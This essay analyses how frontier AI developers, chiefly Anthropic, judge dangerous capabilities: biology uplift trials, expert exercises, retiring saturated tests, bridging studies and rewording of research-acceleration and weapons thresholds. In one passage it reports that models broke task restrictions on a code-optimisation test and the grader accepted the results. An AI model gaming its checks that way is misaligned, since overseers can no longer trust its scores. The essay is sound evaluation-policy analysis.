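Developers sometimes say in advance that passing a test would not be enough to show danger. In 2025 Anthropic described one group of hacking challenges as suitable for ruling out danger because consistent success was "likely a minimum requirement" for meaningful help with cyber operations. Asking for more evidence about a model that later passed would therefore not change what the test meant.

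The answer works only if the complaint is that X is not enough. If the developer says that the test never measured X properly, earlier low scores on it lose their value as evidence too. Anthropic has made this second complaint about a test in which a model designs DNA to get past the checks of companies that synthesise it. The company doubts that scores show whether the designs would work biologically, since the grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some that would fail. Claude Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens, far below the line for even "low concern", so Anthropic was casting doubt on a reassuring result. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but the same doubt means that older models' low scores on the test offer little reassurance.

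Anthropic was less consistent about LAB-Bench, the public biology benchmark. It said in the case of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered its LAB-Bench test valid for ruling out danger. But as Stein-Perlman points out, it later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgment. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as an improved version of the test, but it should have stated it.

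### From knowledge questions to troubleshooting

Developers have responded to the objection by building biology tests that include more of the practical skills that laboratory work requires. The simplest tests only require recalling facts. In the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the model must work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the VCT's questions cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is hard to find on the web.

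Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on VCT, where human experts average 22.1 percent. It also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks about planning how to acquire a pathogen, both above the 0.80 cutoff Anthropic had set. Anthropic accepted these results and concluded that the model may have reached the company's lower biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic training.

In June 2025 developers were more willing to call such results harmless. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not explain how their results supported their conclusions. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not say why o3, with its expert-level scores, had not already reached that point. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro safe because it did not "consistently or completely" enable progress through the hardest stages. This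 argument depends on what the model could not do, but the only results the company gave were from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution. It said that the smaller Sonnet 4 was not dangerous, and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be less capable than a dangerous one and still be dangerous.

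By August 2025 all three developers accepted that their most powerful models might be dangerous, even though these models still could not handle lab equipment. If the lack of practical skill had been enough to make the earlier models safe, it would have made the newer ones safe too. The companies had not proved that their models were dangerous, but they no longer treated the absence of proof as enough to consider them safe. Stein-Perlman's main complaint, that the companies had not explained what results would change their minds, was therefore a good one even if every model in the review was harmless.

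### Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests the model and a person together. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model and compare how well the two groups do. The result reflects both the abilities the model lacks and whether its user can make up for them, so researchers don't have to guess at either.

Early trials tested only written plans. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed this trial and found none at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A trial like this shows whether a model helps people plan, but a novice with a good plan could still fail in the laboratory.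 With so few people, one or two unusually able participants could also change the result.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people in a real laboratory. They recruited participants around Boston who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

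The tasks modelled how a virus is made from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome as completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
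| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that pooled results from all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 percent. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

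### How much the null result shows

The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome, but that does not show that AI models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By Mayo's standard of severity, the trial was a poor test of the claim that the models did not double the odds.

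The study is still the best evidence for the objection. The models included o3 and Claude Opus 4, whose test scores had helped to cause the alarm in 2025, and they ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people with AI models would complete the core tasks, against 12 percent of the others. Both groups did far worse than predicted, and the expected gap did not appear. Experts who see an impressive score on a written test may well overestimate what a beginner can do with the model. Overestimating the danger is harmful because safeguards also get in the way of legitimate research. Anthropic, for instance, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

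A developer whose model scores high on a written test therefore has good reason to run an uplift trial, and some reason to expect a modest effect. That expectation is not enough to justify releasing the model without safeguards before the trial is done, because the earlier trial could not rule out a substantial effect even for the models it tested.

The trial provides less evidence about later models. Participants began with models such as Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk from the most advanced AI.

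How far the result applies to more knowledgeable models depends on why people failed. If they mainly lacked practical skill, such models might not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered more than reading about it. But more than half the people without AI models managed to grow cells, so practical skill was apparently less of a barrier in that task than experts had expected. They had thought it would be hard because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor. In the DNA task, part of the problem was that the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and better models could make fewer of these mistakes.

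The users could improve too. Forty percent of those with AI models never uploaded an image to them. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so just encouraging heavier use might not help.

Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps, which they practised separately. But an attacker might have more than the eight weeks the participants had. A developer that cites this trial to reassure people about a model from late 2026 needs to explain why better answers would not have helped these participants, or run a new trial.

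### Expert exercises and novel weapons

Anthropic's higher biological threshold, for novel weapons, raises a different question because the people using the model would already be trained. Under the definition, which Anthropic reworded in 2026, the model would have to replace a world-leading specialist, which means supplying that specialist's originality and judgment.

In a test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organisers that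 the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. This result counts against the objection that real-world work needs specialist expertise a model can't supply, though five teams are very few.

Anthropic nevertheless judged the model below the threshold. Among other weaknesses, it found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced novel ideas and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. In separate sessions, experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant help comparable to a world-leading expert's. None had ever given a model a 4. But their ratings varied widely. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

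An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold. It objected that the decision relied too heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any third-party check of the decision.

A model below the threshold could still do harm. In June 2026 Anthropic had also judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It applied expanded biological safeguards to both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so whether it declared the threshold crossed made little practical difference.

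Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards. The expert exercise for Mythos 5.2 had two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

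If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams more than seven times as fast. But the graders were estimating something that did not happen, and METR's trial with programmers showed how badly people can misjudge the time AI saves them. Saving a lot of time also doesn't show that a model can replace a rare specialist, because a good research assistant could save time too.

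The main evidence that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold was that no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis, but made subtle and pervasive errors of judgment. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. It would often mislead a team that relied on it for a specialist's judgment.

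This version of the objection is much better than a general remark about laboratory skill, because Anthropic named the missing ability, looked for it and described how the model fell short. But the evidence has two problems. Teams reported significant operational trouble that Anthropic thought might have come from its products and tools instead of the model, so a better-equipped team might have done better. A feasibility score of 3 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a world-leading specialist would have scored in the same 16 hours.

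Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. He saw modest improvement throughout and thought such a small step was unlikely to have made the decisive difference. But he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

His question is reasonable, even if no single number can answer it. Before its next exercise, Anthropic could state which combination of results would count as replacing a specialist. For example, it could require that generalist teams match specialists on feasibility and that experts find no serious errors of judgment. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes the less drastic step of keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks.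 Either approach would require Anthropic to decide, before any team gets a feasibility score of 6, how much that score should worry it.

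## Retiring and replacing tests that models have passed

Deciding in advance how worrying a score would be only helps if the developer sticks to that decision once a model gets the score. A developer can abandon the decision by retiring the test. Developers often have good reasons to retire tests, because models improve quickly and a test that was hard last year may be easy now. But a dangerous capability test serves two purposes, and a developer can have a good reason to stop using it for one and no reason to stop using it for the other.

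A test measures how capable a model is and distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. It also triggers a response, such as closer assessment or stronger safeguards, when a score passes the warning line. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart, but it can still trigger that response. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can't distinguish a 160-kilogram man from a 200-kilogram man, but it still shows that both are too heavy for a ladder with a 120-kilogram limit.

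When the hypothetical developer described earlier retired its troubleshooting test, its recent models had all scored above the warning line. Retiring the test did not make those models less capable. If the developer sets no warning line for the harder test, it has dropped the warning without arguing that the warning was false.

### Why developers need new tests

METR has had trouble finding tasks hard enough to measure models' time horizons. According to its progress report for February 2026, its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so they were a poor measure of models that could do longer work. In January, METR moved to a larger set, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

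Five weeks later the benchmark was nearly saturated again, Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is close to METR's estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, and the top is more than eight working days. The benchmark still had few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long a person would take on many of them.

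Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, another METR update, published on 20 November, that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

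These results are a good reason to replace old tests. More coding problems with automatic graders would only have confirmed that models are good at such problems, and would have missed their weakness in judgment. But the new tasks can be too hard. A task on which every model scores zero is no more useful for comparing models than one they all pass, and it doesn't show how close they are to succeeding.

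### Anthropic's task suites

Anthropic has several times changed the main evidence it uses to judge whether its models could automate AI research. Until late 2025, it relied on automated tasks with cutoffs it had set in advance. It reasoned that a model that failed these tasks could not replace an entry-level researcher, which was the capability threshold at the time. Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) then crossed most of the cutoffs. The table gives some of the results from their system cards.

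| Task | Line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite of small research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.6124 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot (best score) | 12 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task (best score) | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
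| Hard coding problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.24 |

Anthropic described the tasks whose lines Opus 4.5 had crossed as "saturated or close to saturated" and no longer useful for ruling out danger. A test can't rule out danger once a model has scored above its line, but some of these tests had not saturated in the usual sense. The speedup in language-model training doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so that task could still distinguish the two models. Anthropic also described Opus 4.5 as just below saturation on the hard coding problems when it had solved fewer than half of them, so "saturated" in that case can only have meant "over the line".

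Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, really was saturated. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent of the challenges Anthropic used when given a single attempt, and all of them when given 30. A developer whose test is saturated needs a harder one. But when a model crosses a warning line on a test that still works, the developer needs to respond to the warning, and calling the test saturated makes that easy to overlook.

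Anthropic announced in February that it was discontinuing the suite that included the training, robot and compiler tasks, but it listed the same tasks in its system card for Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that followed. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had made a piece of low-level code run 399 times as fast, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6, according to one set of notes on the system card. The task was still useful for comparing models after Anthropic had stopped relying on it as a trigger.

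In Anthropic's defence, it had promised only "closer scrutiny" of a model that scored above 0.6 on the suite of research projects, and it did give Opus 4.6 some. Anthropic also dropped the complex compiler tests, which it estimated would take a person about 40 hours, even though Opus 4.6 scored well below the threshold on them and the results still supported Anthropic's case. A company looking only for reassurance would have kept those tests.

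An earlier retirement did not weaken the warning. In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic dropped two versions of the low-level code task that restricted which changes a model could make, because its models were breaking those restrictions and the grader was accepting the results. The version Anthropic kept had no such restrictions, and Opus 4.5 crossed the threshold on that one too.

The hard coding problems may have failed in a less obvious way, by saturating below their own warning line, so that no model would ever reach it. They come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit found many overly strict graders. Anthropic picked 45 tasks that it considered valid. If 20 of them were in fact impossible to pass, a perfect model would score 25, and a model would have to solve 90 percent of the possible tasks to reach the line of 22.5. The two models' scores of 21 and 21.24 would be consistent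 with such a ceiling, although the models may also have been about equally good at this kind of work.

OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores is the nearest equivalent at another company. OpenAI dropped the test because of problems with the test itself, and as far as outsiders can tell, it had not promised to take any action based on the scores.

### What Anthropic used instead

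Anthropic's task suites could no longer show that its models were below the capability threshold, so it turned to surveys of its own staff. For Opus 4.5, it would count the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 participants believed it could, and the median estimate was twofold.

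This threshold was much more lenient than the one it replaced. Anthropic had set 0.6 conservatively, so that it could be confident about any model that scored below it. On the survey, Anthropic would still have ruled out the ability even if eight of the 18 people had believed that the model could replace a junior researcher. The survey on Opus 4.6 had no threshold, and it also had the flaws that METR later pointed out.

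By August 2026 Anthropic was relying more on trends in AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's threshold by then concerned a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which a trend can measure more directly than a set of tasks can. But the estimate depends on which models are included. Counting Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, as Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

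The August risk report also introduced a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic treated a score of 85 percent as representing a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8 percent.

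Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, but it was 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it many general skills. If so, a general index such as AECI can largely miss a jump in the ability the threshold is about, and Anthropic was right to want a more specific test as well.

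The CoBench threshold serves a different purpose from the old ones. A score above 0.6 on the research suite meant that Anthropic should look more closely, while a score of 85 percent on CoBench would mean that the model could already replace the research staff. Without a lower threshold, CoBench gives no early warning. Three more improvements as large as the one from Mythos Preview to Model 2 would take a model past 85 percent.

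Anthropic also removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. This makes CoBench a better test because it leaves more room for improvement, but it also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If Anthropic had removed 100 of 200 problems, for example, Mythos Preview's score of 54.8 percent on the rest would be equivalent to about 77 percent on the full set. If Model 2 could also solve the removed problems, it would score about 81 percent on the full set, less than 4 points below a line of 85. But Anthropic may well have chosen 85 with the harder problems in mind, in which case the line would be equivalent to 92.5 percent on the full set. A model's apparent distance from the line therefore depends heavily on which problems Anthropic removed.

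| Evidence | Line | When Anthropic set the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite of research projects | 0.6 | Before testing Opus 4.5 | 0.604, then 0.6124 |
| Survey on Opus 4.5 | Under half say it can replace a junior researcher, and median boost below 3× | Unclear; published with the result | 0 of 18; 2× |
| Survey on Opus 4.6 | None | Never | 0 of 16, after follow-up |
| CoBench | 85% | Unclear; published with the scores | 50.3% to 62.8% |

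The research suite's threshold is the only one in the table that was clearly set before the scores came in, and the only one that a model crossed. This doesn't show that Anthropic chose the other thresholds to suit its results, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Anthropic used Mythos Preview's results on the original CoBench problems to choose the final set, so it must have seen those results first.

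Losing the old tests made Anthropic less sure of its conclusion. It rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic was right to lower its confidence when the tests stopped working.

### Translating an old line to a new test

A developer can carry a warning over to a new test with a bridging study, which means running the old and new tests on the same models. Suppose the warning line on the old test is 70. A weaker model scores 40 on the old test and 10 on the new one, and a stronger model scores 95 and 35. A gain of 55 points on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of 25 on the new one. The old line is 30 points above the weaker model's score, so it translates to

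10 + (70 − 40) × 25/55 ≈ 24.

The stronger model scored 35 on the new test, so it is still over the line. If the developer sets the new line at 60, the same model will appear to be comfortably below it. Translating 60 back shows how much more lenient that is. It is equivalent to

40 + (60 − 10) × 55/25 = 150

on the old test, where the highest possible score is 100.

This calculation assumes that a point on the old test is worth the same number of points on the new one at every level. That is doubtful for a saturated test, because near the top a large improvement in ability adds only a few points. One alternative is to assume a linear relationship between the log-odds of the scores (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). This accounts for the way scores bunch together near 0 and 100, and it puts the translated threshold at about 17. A third model that scored 20 on the new test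 would be below the threshold if the scores are related linearly, but above it if their log-odds are.

The verdict on the stronger model is the same whichever choice is made. If models that do better on the old test also do better on the new one, an old score of 70 must correspond to a new score between 10 and 35. To call the stronger model safe, a developer would have to argue that the old line was wrong rather than rely on the change of test.

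Real scales can be far from linear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bridging study that used only a few models on either side of the flat stretch could put the translated line far from where it should be.

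The best remedy is to include a model that scored very close to the old line, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604 on the research suite, where the line was 0.6. Its score on CoBench would be a fair estimate of where the old line falls on that test, with no formula needed. Since much stronger models scored between 50 and 63 percent on CoBench, Opus 4.5 would presumably score lower than that, and far below 85 percent. This would show that the newer models still need closer scrutiny, but not that they are dangerous, because the 0.6 line only marked when closer scrutiny was needed.

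A bridging study works only if the two tests measure similar abilities. Some models may be better at finding the cause of a past problem than at carrying out a small research project, or the reverse. If the two tests ranked models very differently, Anthropic could not convert the old test's threshold into a CoBench score. CoBench would then not be a replacement for the old test, though it might still be a good test.

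METR did something similar to a bridging study when it changed its tasks in January. It re-estimated models' time horizons on the new set and explained why the figures had changed even though the models had not. Most of the change came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from new testing software.

### What should hold in the meantime

Building a new test and working out which score on it matches the old threshold takes time, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. Until a valid replacement exists, a developer should treat the old test's last warning as still in force, both for the model that triggered it and for any stronger model. Otherwise, a model becomes exempt from a warning because it, or its predecessor, scored too high on the test.

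Anthropic came close to this when it published a precautionary report on Opus 4.6, and OpenAI acted on the same principle when it restricted Astra before making its determination. Neither company claimed that the lack of a conclusive test was a reason to be less cautious.

The drawback is that a harmless model might need extra safeguards for months because nobody has finished the test that could clear it. This gives the developer an incentive to rush out a replacement with a lenient threshold. Keeping the old test helps with the delay because it can still clear weak models. A small, cheap model that scored 0.3 on Anthropic's research suite would still be too weak to replace a researcher, however many stronger models had passed. To guard against a lenient threshold, the developer can set it before its newest model takes the test, and publish how the last model to cross the old threshold scored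 on both tests.

More measurement would not be enough by itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing power. These measurements would be useful, but if AI's share of the research grew, no one would have to act until someone set a threshold for that share and a response to crossing it.

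Outsiders may also see less of this evidence than they saw of the old tests. Anyone could read that Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a line of 0.6. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. If Anthropic set a warning line on data like these, the public would have to rely on Anthropic, or on a reviewer with access, to learn that a model had crossed it.

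## Changing or rereading the threshold as results approach it

A developer can also keep the test and accept the score, but change how high a score must be to count as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a well-documented example. The company reworded it during 2026, and by autumn its pace of progress was so close to the threshold that whether it had been crossed depended on how people interpreted the wording.

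### New words and new readings

Rewriting a threshold means changing its words so that a different set of models meets it. Clarifying it means settling which of several possible meanings the old words had. Rereading it means keeping the words but applying them differently.

Suppose a threshold covers models that can "significantly help a novice make a known weapon". A developer that changes this to "guide a novice through every stage" has rewritten the threshold, because a model that helps with three stages out of five could meet the old version but not the new one. A developer that adds a note defining a novice as someone without a biology degree has clarified the threshold, if people could reasonably have disagreed about the word before. A developer that keeps the wording but decides that doubling a novice's chance of success isn't "significant", after treating it as significant a year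 earlier, has reread the threshold.

A developer may call a rewritten threshold a clarification, so it helps to apply both wordings to the same model and see whether the verdict changes. A genuine clarification can also change the verdict if the model crosses the threshold under one meaning but not the other.

Outsiders can detect a change in a policy's wording more easily than a change in how the developer interprets it. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a redline, a copy that marks the changes, and it put four versions into effect between April 2 and July 8, 2026. A redline doesn't show a change in interpretation, so outsiders can notice one only if they know how the developer applied the same words on two occasions.

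### The April clarification

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy described the research threshold as AI being able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers told the company that this was unclear, and Anthropic explained that the phrase could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, defined the threshold more clearly as doubling the rate of progress, which according to the policy "is not the same idea" as doubling productivity. Anthropic said that the new definition did not significantly change the substance.

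The gap between those two meanings is very large, as Cotra (2026) shows with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A lab improves its models by using more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of the same hardware. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the lab has to find better methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double its overall progress. Finding them takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If these are equally important, the speedup in methods is only the square root of the speedup in labour. Cotra rounds the required speedup in methods to between 2 and 3, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double overall progress. She raises this to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

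Under the same model, researchers who are twice as productive would find better methods about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). Cotra assumes that better methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, so overall progress would speed up by only 20 to 30 percent. A lab would therefore double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress.

Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold under the easier reading, which measures productivity rather than progress. When it surveyed its staff about Opus 4.5 in November 2025, their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity. People are bad at making such estimates, as METR's trial with programmers showed, but if Anthropic had chosen the productivity reading, it would have had to explain this result. The clarification was convenient for Anthropic, but it was also fair, because the old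 sentence referred to "AI progress" and is more naturally read that way.

### The new research threshold

Other changes went further. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already had two routes to the research threshold, one based on replacing staff and the other on the pace of progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps both but defines them differently. The table compares the 2024 wording with the July wording as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it.

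| | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff the model could replace | An entry-level researcher working remotely | All of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost |
| Pace that counts | Two average years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Two years of baseline progress in one year |
| Baseline | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 | Both the fastest extended progress seen without significant AI help and the pace expected without it |
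| Role of AI | No separate test | AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling |
| Outlook | No condition | The trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration |
| Evidence allowed | Observed or projected | Observed or expected |

Anthropic made the change between the two columns over several versions. Its August risk report lists the research threshold among the changes since the previous report in February.

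Nearly every change makes the threshold harder to reach. Replacing the whole research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member, and the fastest sustained pace in a period is at least as fast as the average. These changes rewrite the threshold, so Anthropic's term, "updated threshold", is more accurate than "clarification" would be.

There is a good case for at least one of the new conditions. The threshold is supposed to detect AI that improves AI, but under the 2024 wording, a company that doubled its pace of progress by hiring people and buying chips could have met it without automating anything. The new condition fixes this by requiring AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic made this requirement fairly easy to meet, since AI's contribution only has to be plausible.

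The higher baseline is harder to assess. It keeps ordinary improvements in research from counting as AI acceleration, but it also raises how much acceleration Anthropic can accept before it has to respond. The timing was also awkward, because version 3.4 took effect one week before July 15, the cutoff date for the August risk report's assessment of Anthropic's models. That doesn't show that the results prompted the change, but Anthropic could have removed the doubt by judging its July models against both the old and new wording.

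### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic also reworded its higher biological threshold, the one for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test used to be whether a model could "significantly help", and is now whether it could "functionally substitute" for experts. When Anthropic applied the new threshold to Mythos 5.1 in September, it reasoned that rare expert talent is what limits the development of novel weapons. If that is right, a model that saves a weapons team time on literature searches helps it significantly but doesn't remove the main obstacle.

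This is another rewrite, and it may well have affected verdicts. In June, Anthropic hesitantly placed Mythos 5 below the threshold even though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. The model may not have met another part of the old test, such as the requirement that the weapons be novel. But the company understandably found the judgment difficult under the old wording, and the new wording would make it easier. The time that graders estimated Mythos 5.2 saved in its expert exercise also counts for much more under "significantly help" than under "functionally substitute".

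The new wording does give outsiders something specific to look for. A panel of specialists can say whether a model's judgment matches their own, while "significant" help could mean almost anything. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold, but still considers such close calls "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides whether the increase is large enough. He adds that the decisions are good most of the time.

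### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The new research threshold had its first serious test almost immediately, in the risk report Anthropic published on August 14. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had come from other causes, though it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

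Anthropic gave METR a private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR later disclosed about it. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Even so, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

The public sentence accurately reported the central estimate, and Anthropic's belief that the estimate was probably too high supports it. But readers would have assumed a comfortable distance from the threshold. Anthropic kept the same threshold and estimate in both versions but left its doubt out of the public one. That doubt was the most important part because the threshold was meant to give early warning.

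The next public statements didn't help much. On September 1, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends". An average model would fit that description even if the pace of progress had already doubled. Later that month, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic made its next statements in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, the document that describes the company and its risks to investors. In the first version, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on November 2, it added that this had happened before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in the amendment that internal estimates and expectations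 for future models indicated that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

### METR's findings

The shorter of two documents that METR published on November 5 reviewed the August risk report. METR used the private version's figures for one leading indicator to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

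The difference between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is 1.5 percent, far too small for anyone to measure. A company can truthfully report that it is below the threshold at 1.97 and above it at 2.03, but nothing important has changed between the two.

METR's companion assessment covered the pace of progress up to October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. The assessment's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks. AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

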